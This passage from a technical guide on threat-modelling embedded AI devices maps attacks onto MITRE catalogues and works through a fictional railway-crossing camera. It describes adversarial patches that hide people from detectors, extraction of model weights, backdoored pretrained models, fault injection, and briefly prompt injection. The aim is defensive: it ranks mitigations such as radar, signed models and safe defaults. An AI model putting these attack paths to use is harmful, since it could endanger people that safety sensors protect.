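A maker may have legal duties towards a flaw that CVE does not list. The CVE Program counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it allows harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a breach of a security policy. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with digital elements, defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" fits a detector that a printed jacket can fool, and the definition has no exception for imperfect detection. Whether the jacket is a cyber threat is debatable, but a maker would be unwise to assume it has no duties because the flaw has no CVE number.

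From 11 September 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report might apply if an intruder used a pattern against a customer's robot arm, but not if the pattern had worked only in a researcher's laboratory. The Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's medical rules, so the maker of the heart monitor has to consult those rules instead.

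### Other places to look

Zafran, a security company, points to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which classifies AI failures by stage of development. Incident databases collect reports of harm that AI systems have caused. A team can learn from them what goes wrong in practice, but the reports seldom identify the exact version of a model, so the maker usually cannot match them against a parts list. For a detector built from a public model, research papers are often more useful, because a paper on adversarial patches normally names the models it tested.

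The team should record the date, component version and search terms for every search, including those that found nothing. An empty result for the startup code is useful because people do report flaws in such code, but an empty result for the detector would be likely even if a working adversarial patch had been online for a year. The team should mark the detector's row "outside CVE's usual coverage" and test the model itself.

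## Building attack paths from catalogues of attacker behaviour

The team now has a list of threats, most with a weakness type and the result of a CVE search. Rating each threat separately can make a dangerous combination look harmless. For the robot-arm camera, for example, one threat is that someone buys a camera and reads out the detector's weights. This exposes some of the maker's trade secrets but injures nobody. Another threat is that someone computes a pattern that hides people from the detector, which the team might dismiss because the attacker would need the weights. But someone who has read out the weights can compute the pattern and then walk up to the moving arm without being detected.

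### From a list to a path

An attack path is a sequence of steps, each of which gives the attacker something that a later step requires. To build one, the team lists what the attacker needs for each threat and what they gain from it. For example, reading the weights requires a camera and gives white-box access to the model. Computing the pattern requires white-box access and gives a design that someone can print on a jacket. The team draws an arrow from one threat to another wherever the first provides what the second requires.

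Tactics are the goals that attackers usually have along the way, such as getting in, running code and stealing data, so checking a path against them helps to find missing steps. If a path includes data theft from a victim's device but has nothing under "Initial Access", the team has probably forgotten to ask how the attacker got in.

The columns of the ATT&CK matrix are tactics, arranged from left to right in the rough order of an attack. Rees warns in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* that this order is not a strict timeline, because attackers skip columns and return to earlier ones. So the team should order the steps in an attack path by what each step requires.

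Attack Flow, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), is a tool for drawing attack paths. CTID's *Blog Posts* present version 4 as a way to turn evidence from incidents into connected flows. A new camera has no incidents yet, but its maker can draw the same kind of diagram from the threat list.

### ESTM: attackers inside a device

MITRE has extended ATT&CK to embedded systems with ESTM and to AI with ATLAS. *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix* (Zuniga, Janson and colleagues, 2025) traces ESTM to work in 2020 on assessing complex systems with embedded parts, which existing frameworks fit poorly, especially in aircraft electronics. MITRE merged ATT&CK's Enterprise, Mobile and ICS matrices, examined every entry, and kept those that could apply to an embedded system. The first version started from ATT&CK 8.2. ATT&CK is now at version 20, so ESTM may lack relevant entries added since.

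ESTM 3.0 has 13 tactics: Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact. The names come from ATT&CK, but most of the definitions refer to "an embedded system or component", so an attack path can run between parts of a single device.

Zuniga and colleagues give an example from a 2021 security competition about drones. The attacker comes from an office network and gets into the drone through its radio (Initial Access). A memory error lets them run code (Execution). They then cross a serial connection to the drone's processor (Lateral Movement), run a service there and send data out (Exfiltration). Lateral movement in an office usually means going from one computer to another, but here the attacker moves between chips. The confused deputy attack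 through the accelerator also fits this pattern.

ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix also has a tactic called Resource Development, which covers what attackers buy, build or steal to prepare for an attack. ESTM has no such tactic, so it has no obvious place to record an attacker buying a second camera to study.

ESTM, like EMB3D, includes proofs of concept and theoretical techniques, so an attack path built from its entries may contain steps no attacker has taken.

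MITRE intends the two embedded catalogues to work together. EMB3D lists power analysis and cache timing as threats, and ESTM has a technique called "Side-Channel Attack" (EST000067). Zuniga and colleagues place this technique under Privilege Escalation and explain it with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let a program read data it has no right to. Someone who measures a camera's power use to recover its model's weights already holds the camera and wants the data, so Collection would be a better tactic for this step. The team can use the technique's number and record Collection as the tactic. In August 2025 MITRE was still working on a full mapping from EMB3D's threats to ESTM's techniques.

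### ATLAS: attackers who target a model

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), in the data file for July, has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them refer to a corresponding ATT&CK tactic, and two are specific to AI:

- **AI Model Access** covers every way of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to access to the place where its sensor collects data. Reading the camera's weights and standing in front of its lens both count.
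- **AI Attack Staging** covers preparation aimed at the target model, such as training an imitation, poisoning the model or crafting adversarial data. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to counter.

The two additions cover work that attackers do on their own computers, for which ESTM has no tactic. An attacker might spend a week at home computing a pattern that the attack depends on, without entering, changing or damaging anything that belongs to the victim.

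Some of the other ATLAS tactics are narrower than their names suggest. Defense Evasion means avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. Wearing a patterned jacket that fools a burglar alarm's camera comes close to this. Wearing the same jacket in front of the robot arm belongs under Impact, because the camera there is meant to protect people from the arm, not to detect intruders. The team therefore has to know what the device is for before it can choose the tactic.

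The link from this tactic to ATT&CK is also out of date. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion in the Enterprise matrix into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to the security company SCYTHE, Stealth kept the old number, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. ATLAS still links to TA0005, so a team that follows the link will find techniques for hiding but could miss those for disabling an alarm.

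Each ATLAS technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, for instance in a security exercise, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. Even the lowest level requires a working attack, so a theoretical threat from ESTM or EMB3D would not qualify.

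A platform label shows which kinds of AI a technique concerns. The following entries are from the start of the list:

| Technique | Maturity | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases | Demonstrated | Enterprise |
| – Journals and Conference Proceedings | Feasible | Enterprise |
| Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Demonstrated | Enterprise |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Realized | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |
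| – Datasets | Demonstrated | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |

A team with a person detector should keep the list's "Enterprise" entries as well as those for "Predictive AI". Filtering for "Predictive AI" alone would hide "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis", in which the attacker looks for published attacks on the same class of model. Someone who wanted to defeat a detector built on a public model would probably start there. For maturity, the team should use the level of the most specific entry that applies. For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" is rated Realized, but its sub-technique for data sets is only rated Demonstrated.

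ATLAS takes embedded devices into account in its definition of Initial Access, which mentions edge devices, such as a sensor platform, with the AI on board. But its definition of Collection lists software repositories, container registries, model repositories and object stores as common sources, and its definition of Exfiltration describes stealing data from a network. Neither fits the copying of weights from a chip on a workbench well. None of the 16 tactic definitions mentions side channels, fault injection or accelerators, so a team facing such a threat should start from ESTM and then search the text of ATLAS's techniques for the same method.

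### Agents, language models and ATT&CK v20

In September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques under 15 tactics in ATLAS. By November, ATLAS had 84 techniques and 16 tactics, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. An October update, made with Zenity Labs, added 14 techniques concerning AI agents, which are models that take actions on their own. The sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, also dates from October. In its definition, MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user.

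Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with industry had produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies by April 2026. The project concentrated on agents and language models, and its first practice attacks included prompt injection against company chatbots. The 16 companies that MITRE thanks include Siemens, five banks and several security firms, but most of the group was probably more concerned with office software than with cameras.

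Most of this growth is irrelevant to a heart monitor that only classifies signals, so the total number of ATLAS techniques is a poor measure of how well the catalogue covers such a device. The growth matters more for a robot that takes spoken orders through a language model. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a team should record which release it used.

The new Lateral Movement tactic can still matter to the heart monitor's maker because its definition includes moving towards model registries and training pipelines, which are on the maker's own network. An attacker could enter through a phishing email, reach the training pipeline, and change the model before the maker signs it. The altered model would then reach every monitor as a validly signed update. ATT&CK covers the phishing email and ATLAS covers the rest of the attack on the maker's network, so this path is easier to describe with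 the catalogues than one that starts with opening the monitor.

ATT&CK now includes attacks on AI. MITRE describes the new Enterprise techniques in version 20 as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". Rees marks Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) as new under Execution. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read later. A Japanese news report, 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, states that the release also covers taking data out through AI agents. Other entries, such as "Query Public AI Services" under Reconnaissance, cover attackers' use of AI as a tool.

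Prompt injection does not apply to a person detector or a heart monitor, because neither takes instructions in words. It could apply to a robot that reads signs with a language model, since someone could put up a sign that contains instructions. The maker of a device with an ordinary classifier gains little from the AI techniques in version 20.

### From CWE through CAPEC to ATT&CK

A team that has already assigned CWE numbers can sometimes use them to find the matching attacker behaviour through MITRE's Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC). Each CAPEC attack pattern describes a common way to exploit a type of weakness. Many CWE entries list related CAPEC patterns, and some of those patterns name an ATT&CK technique.

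The chain works for some of the threats to an embedded AI device and breaks for others:

| Threat | Weakness | Attack pattern | Attacker behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged model update | CWE-494 | CAPEC-186, Malicious Software Update | ATT&CK: Supply Chain Compromise |
| Voltage glitch during inference | CWE-1247 | CAPEC-624, Hardware Fault Injection | No match in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix |
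| Patterned jacket | CWE-1039 | No close pattern | ATLAS: Craft Adversarial Data |
| Backdoor in a pretrained model | No fitting entry for the hidden behaviour | No starting point | ATLAS: poisoning, under AI Attack Staging |

Even the complete chain for the forged update doesn't quite match the attack. Supply Chain Compromise covers tampering with a product before the customer receives it, but the heart monitor's attacker may pretend to be the owner's phone months after the sale. The chain gives the team a candidate technique, which it should compare with what the attacker does.

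The voltage glitch matches a catalogued weakness and attack pattern but no ATT&CK technique, because ATT&CK documents what real attackers have done, and published fault attacks come mostly from laboratories. This gap has little to do with machine learning, since a glitch that defeats a signature check at boot also has no matching technique.

The chain breaks earlier for the jacket, because CAPEC mainly covers attacks on conventional software, hardware, supply chains and people. The team has to use its own judgement to get from CWE-1039 to ATLAS. ATLAS links its entries to ATT&CK where there is an equivalent, but not to CWE. For example, "Search Open Technical Databases" has an ATT&CK link, but "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" does not.

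A broken chain is therefore weak evidence about the threat. A program that follows the links automatically would find a technique for the forged update but none for the jacket, and a reader could conclude that nobody knows how to carry out the jacket attack.

### Hardware attacks under ATT&CK's headings

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) placed hardware attacks in ATT&CK by hand in *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, a survey of attacks on compound AI systems. These systems combine several models with databases and other software. Most run in data centres, but the hardware attacks on them are largely the same as those on embedded devices.

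The survey combines ATT&CK's tactics into five stages:

| Stage | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and Initial Access | Poisoning training data, getting onto the same machine as the victim |
| Resource Development | Sharing memory with the victim, exploiting faulty access control |
| Privilege Escalation and Execution | Competing for hardware, confused deputy attacks |
| Collection and Exfiltration | Power traces, running times, wrong classifications, denial of service |
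| Impact | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |

It also sorts attacks by access: remote software access, privileged software access, digital hardware access (such as reading a chip's performance counters) and physical hardware access.

The survey uses ATT&CK's headings loosely. It places the poisoning of training data under reconnaissance, although poisoning changes the model. It also lists wrong classifications beside power traces under "Collection and Exfiltration", although a wrong classification is an effect of an attack rather than information the attacker gathers. A team that copied these placements could not compare its attack paths with ones that follow MITRE's definitions.

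The survey's examples of combined attacks are more useful. Researchers studying adversarial examples or model copying often assume that the attacker knows something about the model, such as its architecture. Banerjee and colleagues show that a hardware attack can supply this knowledge, so an assumption that looks unrealistic in one paper can be met by an attack described in another. In one case, the attacker watches how a model uses the hardware and works out the number and size of its layers. They then train several imitations on the model's outputs until one is about as accurate as the original.

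In a second case, the attacker uses a method such as TBT to find which bits to flip with Rowhammer. If the target is an embedded device, the attacker could search a copy of the model taken from a shop-bought unit, and would need to run code on the victim's device only to flip the bits.

In a third, someone slips a malicious package into the victim's software. The package signals when each layer starts, so that an attacker who measures running times gets cleaner data. Because it doesn't steal anything itself, a team that rated it alone would probably find it harmless.

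Banerjee and colleagues also want a severity score that accounts for the attacker's access, and argue that remotely exploitable flaws affect more systems than flaws that require physical access. This argument is reasonable for a cloud service but misleading for a mass-produced device, because opening one unit can reveal the model weights used in every unit.

### One path from two catalogues

ESTM describes attacks on the device and ATLAS describes attacks on the model, so a path that involves both the device and the model has to use both catalogues. The generic path below starts with a purchase and ends with harm to someone other than the buyer. Entries in the table are tactics unless labelled otherwise.

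| Step | ESTM | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy a device of the same type as the victim's | None | Resource Development |
| 2. Open it and get access to its chips | Initial Access | Initial Access |
| 3. Recover the weights | Collection; technique Side-Channel Attack if the attacker measures power or timing | Collection, which leads to AI Model Access |
| 4. Compute an adversarial example offline | None | AI Attack Staging, technique Craft Adversarial Data |
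| 5. Find out which model version the victim's device runs | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| 6. Rely on both devices reacting alike | None | None |
| 7. Get in front of the victim's sensor | None | AI Model Access |
| 8. Cause a wrong answer and its consequences | Impact | Impact |

A team that read only the ESTM column would see an attacker break into a device and steal data, and then an unexplained effect on a different device. The ATLAS column has fewer gaps, but its definitions are little help with the physical work in step 3. Both definitions of Impact in step 8 refer to systems and data, so the team should add the injury to a person in its own words.

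Step 6 has no entry because it is a condition, and the catalogues list actions. Lateral Movement doesn't fit because it means reaching another system, and here the attacker takes only knowledge from one device to the other. The maker created the condition by putting the same weights in every unit. The maker could weaken it by shipping several differently trained versions of the model, but would then have to validate each version and test whether patterns carry over between them.

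Nobody at the maker or the victim's site can observe the first four steps, because they happen on the attacker's property. Monitoring can help only from step 5 onwards, and perhaps not until step 7. The maker has to counter the early steps through design, for example by making the weights harder to read.

A path usually has side roads, and a defence that blocks one of them may achieve less than it seems to. An attacker who cannot read the weights can still train an imitation on the device's answers, as Huckelberry and colleagues did. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of reading the weights, and if that fails, a 50% chance of building a good enough imitation. They then get a usable model with a probability of

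1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

If a pattern computed on either model works in front of the victim's camera 30% of the time, the whole path succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Perfect protection of the weights would lower this to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A light curtain in front of the robot arm would not change these probabilities, but it would stop the arm even when the pattern worked. The numbers are invented, and a real team will seldom have good estimates, but the example shows that a defence near the end of the path, after the alternative routes have joined, can prevent more harm than one near the beginning.

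The evidence for a path is also weaker than the evidence for its steps. Researchers have demonstrated steps 3, 4 and 8 in separate experiments, each with its own chip, model and assumptions. For instance, side-channel measurements may give only approximate weights, and an experiment that started from exact weights does not show how well a pattern made from approximate ones would work. The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues bypassed the lens and so skipped step 7. The team should therefore check, for every arrow in the path, whether the experiment behind one step produced what the next step's experiment required. Where it did not, the team can mark the arrow as untested and try that step on its own device.

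## A worked threat model of a camera that runs an object detector

Suppose a company makes a camera for level crossings, where a road crosses a railway at the same level. The camera, its costs and its error rates are fictional, but the catalogue entries are real.

After the barriers close, the camera looks for cars and people on the tracks. It runs embedded Linux and takes ten frames per second, which it passes through a detector with 8-bit weights on an accelerator. If at least three of the last five frames contain an obstacle, it alerts the signal controller, which keeps the train's signal at red. Otherwise the camera sends no alert and the controller lets the train through. The company built the detector from a pretrained model and sends new versions over the railway's network. Technicians can also upload a model by hand through a maintenance page.

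### Ten threats and their catalogue entries

The team ticks the camera's properties in MITRE's *EMB3D Properties to Threats Mapping*, which can save the candidate threats as a file for a spreadsheet. The team then adds these threats to the model and looks for entries in the other catalogues. The ESTM numbers come from MITRE's *Techniques*. A real table would have many more than ten rows.

| Threat | EMB3D | CWE | CVE record to expect | ESTM or ATLAS technique |
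|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal in model upload | TID-323 | CWE-22 | Flaw in a camera's web server | ESTM: Exploitation of Remote Services (EST000132) |
| Unsigned model update | TID-211 | CWE-494 | Firmware update without a signature check | ESTM: Operational Data Files (EST000061) |
| Unsafe model loading | TID-326 | CWE-502 | Unsafe deserialisation in a machine-learning library | ATLAS: Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) |
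| Adversarial patch | None | CWE-1039 | None | ATLAS: Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| Backdoored pretrained model | None | None | None | ATLAS: Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) |
| Latency flood | None | CWE-407 | None | ESTM: Denial of Service (EST000194) |
| Weights read from flash | TID-108 | CWE-312 | None | ATLAS: Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) |
| Weights inferred by side channel | TID-101, TID-102 | CWE-1300 | Leak of a cryptographic key from the chip | ESTM: Side Channel Attack (EST000067) |
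| Weights changed by faults | TID-105, TID-110 | CWE-1247, CWE-1319 | Glitch that defeats secure boot | ESTM: Fault Injection (EST000068) |
| Accelerator reaching other memory | TID-107 | CWE-441 | Accelerator without memory isolation | ESTM: Improper Memory Management (EST000026) |

"None" means that no entry fits well, even if a team could stretch one. The EMB3D column has three empty cells, CWE has one, and CVE has four. The last column has no empty cells, partly because it draws on two catalogues. ESTM alone has no entry for the patch. Two of the filled CVE cells are weak matches, because the records to expect for side channels and faults concern keys and secure boot rather than weights.

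### The rows that fit badly

**Path traversal** is a flaw in which a file name makes a program read or write outside the folder it should use. If the maintenance page saves each upload under the name the sender chose, an attacker could pick a name that overwrites a program instead of adding a model. MITRE's *TID-323* describes only the reverse case, in which a web server hands out files it should keep private, but CWE-22 covers both.

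*CVE-2026-22876* (2026) describes a flaw in TOA's TRIFORA 3 network cameras that lets any logged-in user, even one with only monitoring rights, retrieve arbitrary files. On the crossing camera, a similar flaw could expose the model, which an attacker could use to compute a patch.

Three ATLAS techniques together describe the patch. The attacker makes the pattern (*Physical Countermeasures*), brings it into view (*Physical Environment Access*) and makes the detector miss something (*Evade AI Model*). The nearest ESTM technique, Non-Self Originated Sensor Signal (EST000030), covers outside signals, such as a laser, that trigger malware or disturb a circuit, but a printed pattern does neither. *Physical Countermeasures* also mentions laser pointers and lamps that degrade a sensor, which suggests an eleventh threat, that someone could dazzle the camera.

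The EMB3D entries closest to the **latency flood** are about messages. MITRE's TID-405 covers messages that use up a device's network resources, and TID-404 covers a message that locks the device up, sometimes until someone restarts it. In a latency flood, the camera instead sees a picture full of phantom objects, and it recovers when the picture leaves its view. A team that wrote TID-405 into the cell might choose the mitigation "Network Request Processing Limits", which would not protect against an image.

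MITRE classes the backdoor under *Manipulate AI Model*, which covers changed weights, a changed architecture, and malware that runs when a program loads the model. The technique therefore appears in two rows of the table, for threats that need quite different defences.

The easiest kind of backdoor to find is a small separate network, added to the model, that changes its answer for certain inputs. MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture* describes this attack. The maker can detect it by comparing the layers in the file with the expected architecture. The comparison would also reveal added operations that slow the model, which the same entry mentions, but not a backdoor in the weights of the ordinary layers.

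A voltage pulse that alters a weight doesn't fit neatly under MITRE's TID-105 or TID-110. MITRE's ESTM handles the pulse better because its definition of Fault Injection includes bit flips in memory. But that definition covers only power and electromagnetic methods, so it leaves out Rowhammer.

For the accelerator, MITRE's EMB3D suggests three weaknesses under *TID-107*. Two of them, overlapping memory ranges (CWE-1260) and operations outside a buffer (CWE-119), are different mistakes from the accelerator's confused deputy flaw. The third, improper access control (CWE-284), is a pillar that covers almost anything. CWE-441, "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary", is a closer match. TID-107 also cites no CVE record, so a team that relied on EMB3D for examples would miss CVE-2025-66425.

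### Evidence and ratings

The team rates each threat as if the camera had no mitigations yet. A threat is *high* if it can hide an obstacle from the signal controller and the attacker needs only network access or a place in the camera's view. It is *medium* if it can hide an obstacle, but only through a supplier or after another attack has succeeded. It is *low* if it hides nothing by itself, or if it requires access that would allow a much easier attack.

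| Threat | Evidence | Rating | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal in model upload | Attackers have used such flaws in network products | High | The camera chooses the file name |
| Unsigned model update | Attackers have replaced firmware this way | High | Signature check on the camera |
| Unsafe model loading | Attackers have used it in other software | Medium | A file format that holds only data |
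| Adversarial patch | A test team fooled a commercial face-identification service | High | Second sensor |
| Backdoored pretrained model | Laboratory | Medium | Trusted source, comparison of layers, second sensor |
| Latency flood | Laboratory, on edge hardware | High | Limit on boxes before merging, safe default in the controller |
| Weights read from flash | Proof of concept on an industrial controller | Low | Encrypted storage |
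| Weights inferred by side channel | Laboratory, on several embedded chips | Low | None for now |
| Weights changed by faults | Laboratory, mostly on microcontrollers | Low | Model check at every start, second sensor |
| Accelerator reaching other memory | Demonstrated on six of seven accelerators | Medium | Memory limits for the accelerator |

The evidence for the patch comes from an ATLAS case study reproduced on PromptRiskDB, a site about attacks on AI. The testers had a valid account with a face identification service, trained an imitation of its model, and used the imitation to design a pattern that worked when printed. An attacker who buys a crossing camera would have at least as much access. But the result is only a rough guide, because a face fills most of the picture that an identification service receives, whereas a car on a crossing may be small and partly hidden.

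Unsafe loading is well documented, but little of the evidence comes from cameras. CIRCL's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* counts more than 5,000 vulnerabilities under CWE-502. One from May 2026 is in Ludwig, a machine-learning framework whose prediction function unsafely loads data sets supplied as pickle files. The dangerous file in that case is the data set rather than the model, so the team should check every kind of file its tools open.

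An attacker could unsolder the flash memory from a crossing camera and read it with a commercial programmer. MITRE's *TID-108* cites researchers who did this with two memory chips from a Siemens S7-1500 industrial controller. An attacker could also read the memory through an open debugging port, which is the threat in MITRE's *TID-115*. Reading the flash memory is still rated low, because the high rating for the patch already assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model.

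The low rating for faults applies to attacks at the pole, where a person with a pulse generator could more easily cut the cable or cover the lens. But an attacker can also buy a camera and inject faults into it at home. *TID-105* describes how researchers used a power glitch to read the protected startup code of Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. They found a buffer overflow in the code that Nvidia could not patch in devices already on the market. For a camera with such a chip, a glitch could matter more as the first step of an attack path than as a way to change a model weight.

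The catalogues help more with some entries in the last column than with others. MITRE lists EMB3D mitigations for path traversal (MID-075) and deserialisation (MID-077). D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attacks to suitable defences through the files, processes and other "artifacts" that an attack involves. It includes the ATLAS techniques in the table, but MITRE has not yet defined artifacts for any of them, so this method finds no defences for the patch or the backdoor.

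### Scoring the upload flaw with CVSS 4.0

The severity figures in CVE records usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and released version 4.0 in 2023. The analyst chooses values for eleven base metrics. Five describe how hard the attack is, three describe its effects on the vulnerable system, and three describe its effects on any other systems, which CVSS calls "subsequent systems".

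Suppose that only administrators can upload a model to the crossing camera:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The maintenance page is on the railway's network |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker has no protection to get around |
| Attack requirements | None | The flaw works on every camera in its normal setup |
| Privileges required | High | The attacker needs an administrator's login |
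| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the camera | High for all three | The attacker can replace programs |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems | None for all three, at first | The analyst has not yet considered the signal controller |

Version 4.0 sorts the possible combinations of these values into 270 groups, scores each group based on experts' comparisons, and then adjusts that score slightly for the exact values. The score here is 8.6, which is "high" (7.0 to 8.9). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-24494* (2025) gives the same score to a real flaw that combines path traversal with an upload function and requires an administrator's account to exploit. That flaw scores only 7.2 under version 3 of CVSS, so a team should not rank scores from different versions against each other.

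Small changes in the flaw change the score. It rises to 9.3 if the attacker needs no login, as in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-22097*, which concerns a firmware update without a signature check. It falls to 6.9 if an administrator can only download files, as in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-21095* (2025).

The effect on the signal controller is harder to score. If an attacker who controls the camera can make the controller let a train through, the effect on a subsequent system's integrity is high and the score rises above 9, which is "critical". If another sensor can still stop the train, the effect is low at most and the score stays at 8.6. The camera's maker therefore can't settle the score without knowing how the railway uses the alert. The railway can adjust the score itself with CVSS's environmental metrics, which let it mark an effect on a subsequent system as "safety" if someone could be injured.

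CVSS works reasonably well for this row because the flaw either works or doesn't. It suits the patch less well, partly because none of its attack vectors fits a person who holds a printed board in front of the camera. "Physical" is the obvious choice, but it lowers the score and means touching or manipulating the device, whereas this attacker can stand across the road. The patch's effect on integrity also depends on how often it works, and CVSS offers only "none", "low" and "high". A patch that works on one approach in a hundred could get the same score as one that works on most of them.

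### Three detections in five frames

Let *p* be the probability that the detector finds an obstacle in a single frame. The camera misses the obstacle if it finds it in none, one or two of five frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of a miss is the binomial sum

*P*(miss) = (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ + 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³

The factors 5 and 10 count the ways in which one or two detections can fall among the five frames. Suppose the detector normally finds an obstacle in 95% of frames, and a patch reduces this to 40%:

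| Detections in five frames | Normal (*p* = 0.95) | With the patch (*p* = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00003% | 7.8% |
| One | 0.003% | 25.9% |
| Two | 0.11% | 34.6% |
| Total: obstacle missed | 0.12% | 68.3% |

The patch makes the detector miss 60% of frames instead of 5%, which is 12 times as many, but the camera misses almost 600 times as many obstacles. A three-in-five rule suppresses occasional errors very well but stops helping once errors are more common than correct answers.

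The sum is also wrong, because the frames are not independent: a car that has stopped on the tracks shows the camera the same patch at the same angle in the same light each time. In the most extreme case, the detector finds a given obstacle either in every frame or in none:

| | Independent frames | Fully dependent frames |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, five frames | 0.12% missed | 5% missed |
| With the patch, five frames | 68% missed | 60% missed |
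| With the patch, ten seconds | Less than 0.05% missed | 60% missed |

For the last row, the camera has 100 frames, or 20 separate groups of five. If the frames were independent, the probability that the patch succeeds in all 20 groups would be 0.683²⁰, or about 0.05%, and overlapping groups would lower it further. An engineer who assumed independence would conclude that the patch is harmless as long as the camera captures ten seconds of frames, but the extra time doesn't help at all if the frames are dependent.

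A real camera will be somewhere in between, and the team can find out where only by testing. They should count barrier closures, not frames, because a thousand frames of one parked car are closer to one observation than to a thousand. If the camera misses nothing in 59 staged closures with different patches, vehicles and weather, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of closures under such conditions, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This result applies only to the kinds of patch tested, and an attacker may find a better one.

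The row for the patch should therefore contain a measured rate per closure and the test conditions. If a customer insists on a CVSS score, the team can put it beside that rate.

### Spending twenty weeks

The maker can afford 20 weeks of engineering before the next release. Cheaper changes come first where they remove a high rating, but the largest item is outside the camera:

| Mitigation | Weeks | What it leaves over | Test |
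|---|---|---|---|
| Radar with its own line to the signal controller | 8 | Objects that the radar misses, and more false stops | Stage closures with patched obstacles |
| Signature and version check for models, at installation and at every start | 4 | A backdoor that was there before signing, and a stolen signing key | Try to install a model with one changed byte, then a genuine old one |
| Safe default: the controller holds the train unless it receives a recent, authenticated "clear" message | 3 | A camera that wrongly reports "clear" | Unplug the camera, then delay its messages |
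| Uploads under names that the camera chooses, in a format that holds only data | 2 | Memory errors in the loader | Upload files with forbidden names and damaged contents |
| Memory limits for the accelerator from the start of boot | 2 | Other programs that use the accelerator | Have a test program request the operating system's memory through the accelerator |
| Limit on the number of boxes before merging | 1 | Real obstacles that the limit discards | Replay crowded frames and measure the time on the device |

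In the original design, the controller treated silence from the camera as an empty crossing, so a latency flood, a crash or a cut cable had the same effect as an empty crossing. With the safe default, each of these faults keeps the signal red. However, anyone can now stop the trains by cutting the cable. Staff who face a long queue of trains will want a way to override the camera, and the override then needs its own row in the table.

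The radar helps when the camera reports a wrong result with high confidence, which a safe default does not catch. A printed pattern has little effect on a radar echo. Suppose the radar misses 2% of obstacles, regardless of what is printed on them. With the patch, the camera misses 60% to 68%, so both sensors miss the same obstacle only 1.2% to 1.4% of the time. The radar also helps against a backdoor or a flipped weight, even if nobody identifies the fault in the model. It needs its own line that bypasses the camera's processor, because if that processor combined the two sensors, an attacker who got in through the maintenance page would control both.

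Each sensor can also stop a train for no reason. If each does so once in 1,000 trains, and 100 trains pass per day, the railway gets a false stop about every five days, instead of every ten with one sensor. Neither sensor can help someone who walks onto the tracks after the train has passed its signal.

Adversarial training is the obvious alternative to the radar and would take an estimated six weeks. If it raised detection under the patch from 40% to 70% of frames, the camera would still miss 16% of patched obstacles if frames are independent and 30% if they are fully dependent. That would be a large improvement for a camera that has to work alone, but much smaller than the improvement from the radar.

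Changing the alarm rule would cost almost nothing, but it would cause too many false alarms. If one detection in five frames were enough to raise the alarm, the patch would hide an obstacle 7.8% of the time with independent frames, though still 60% with dependent ones. Suppose the detector also reports an object that isn't there in 1% of frames. With independent frames, the three-in-five rule would then give a false alarm in about one group of five in 100,000, and the one-in-five rule in about one in 20. At ten frames per second, that second rate would soon lead the railway to switch the camera off.

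The memory limits need no extra hardware because the camera's chip already has an IOMMU. Rabin (2024), in *Direct Memory Access (DMA) attacks*, warns that many Linux distributions are vulnerable to DMA attacks by default, and that attackers don't always need physical access. Backslash Security reproduces CWE's advice to use the IOMMU from the start of the boot process, since a device that can reach memory before the limits are in place may already have read or changed data there. On this camera, the IOMMU can't isolate programs from each other when they use the accelerator if the accelerator has one page table for all of them. The maker can accept that risk as long as only its own detector uses the accelerator.

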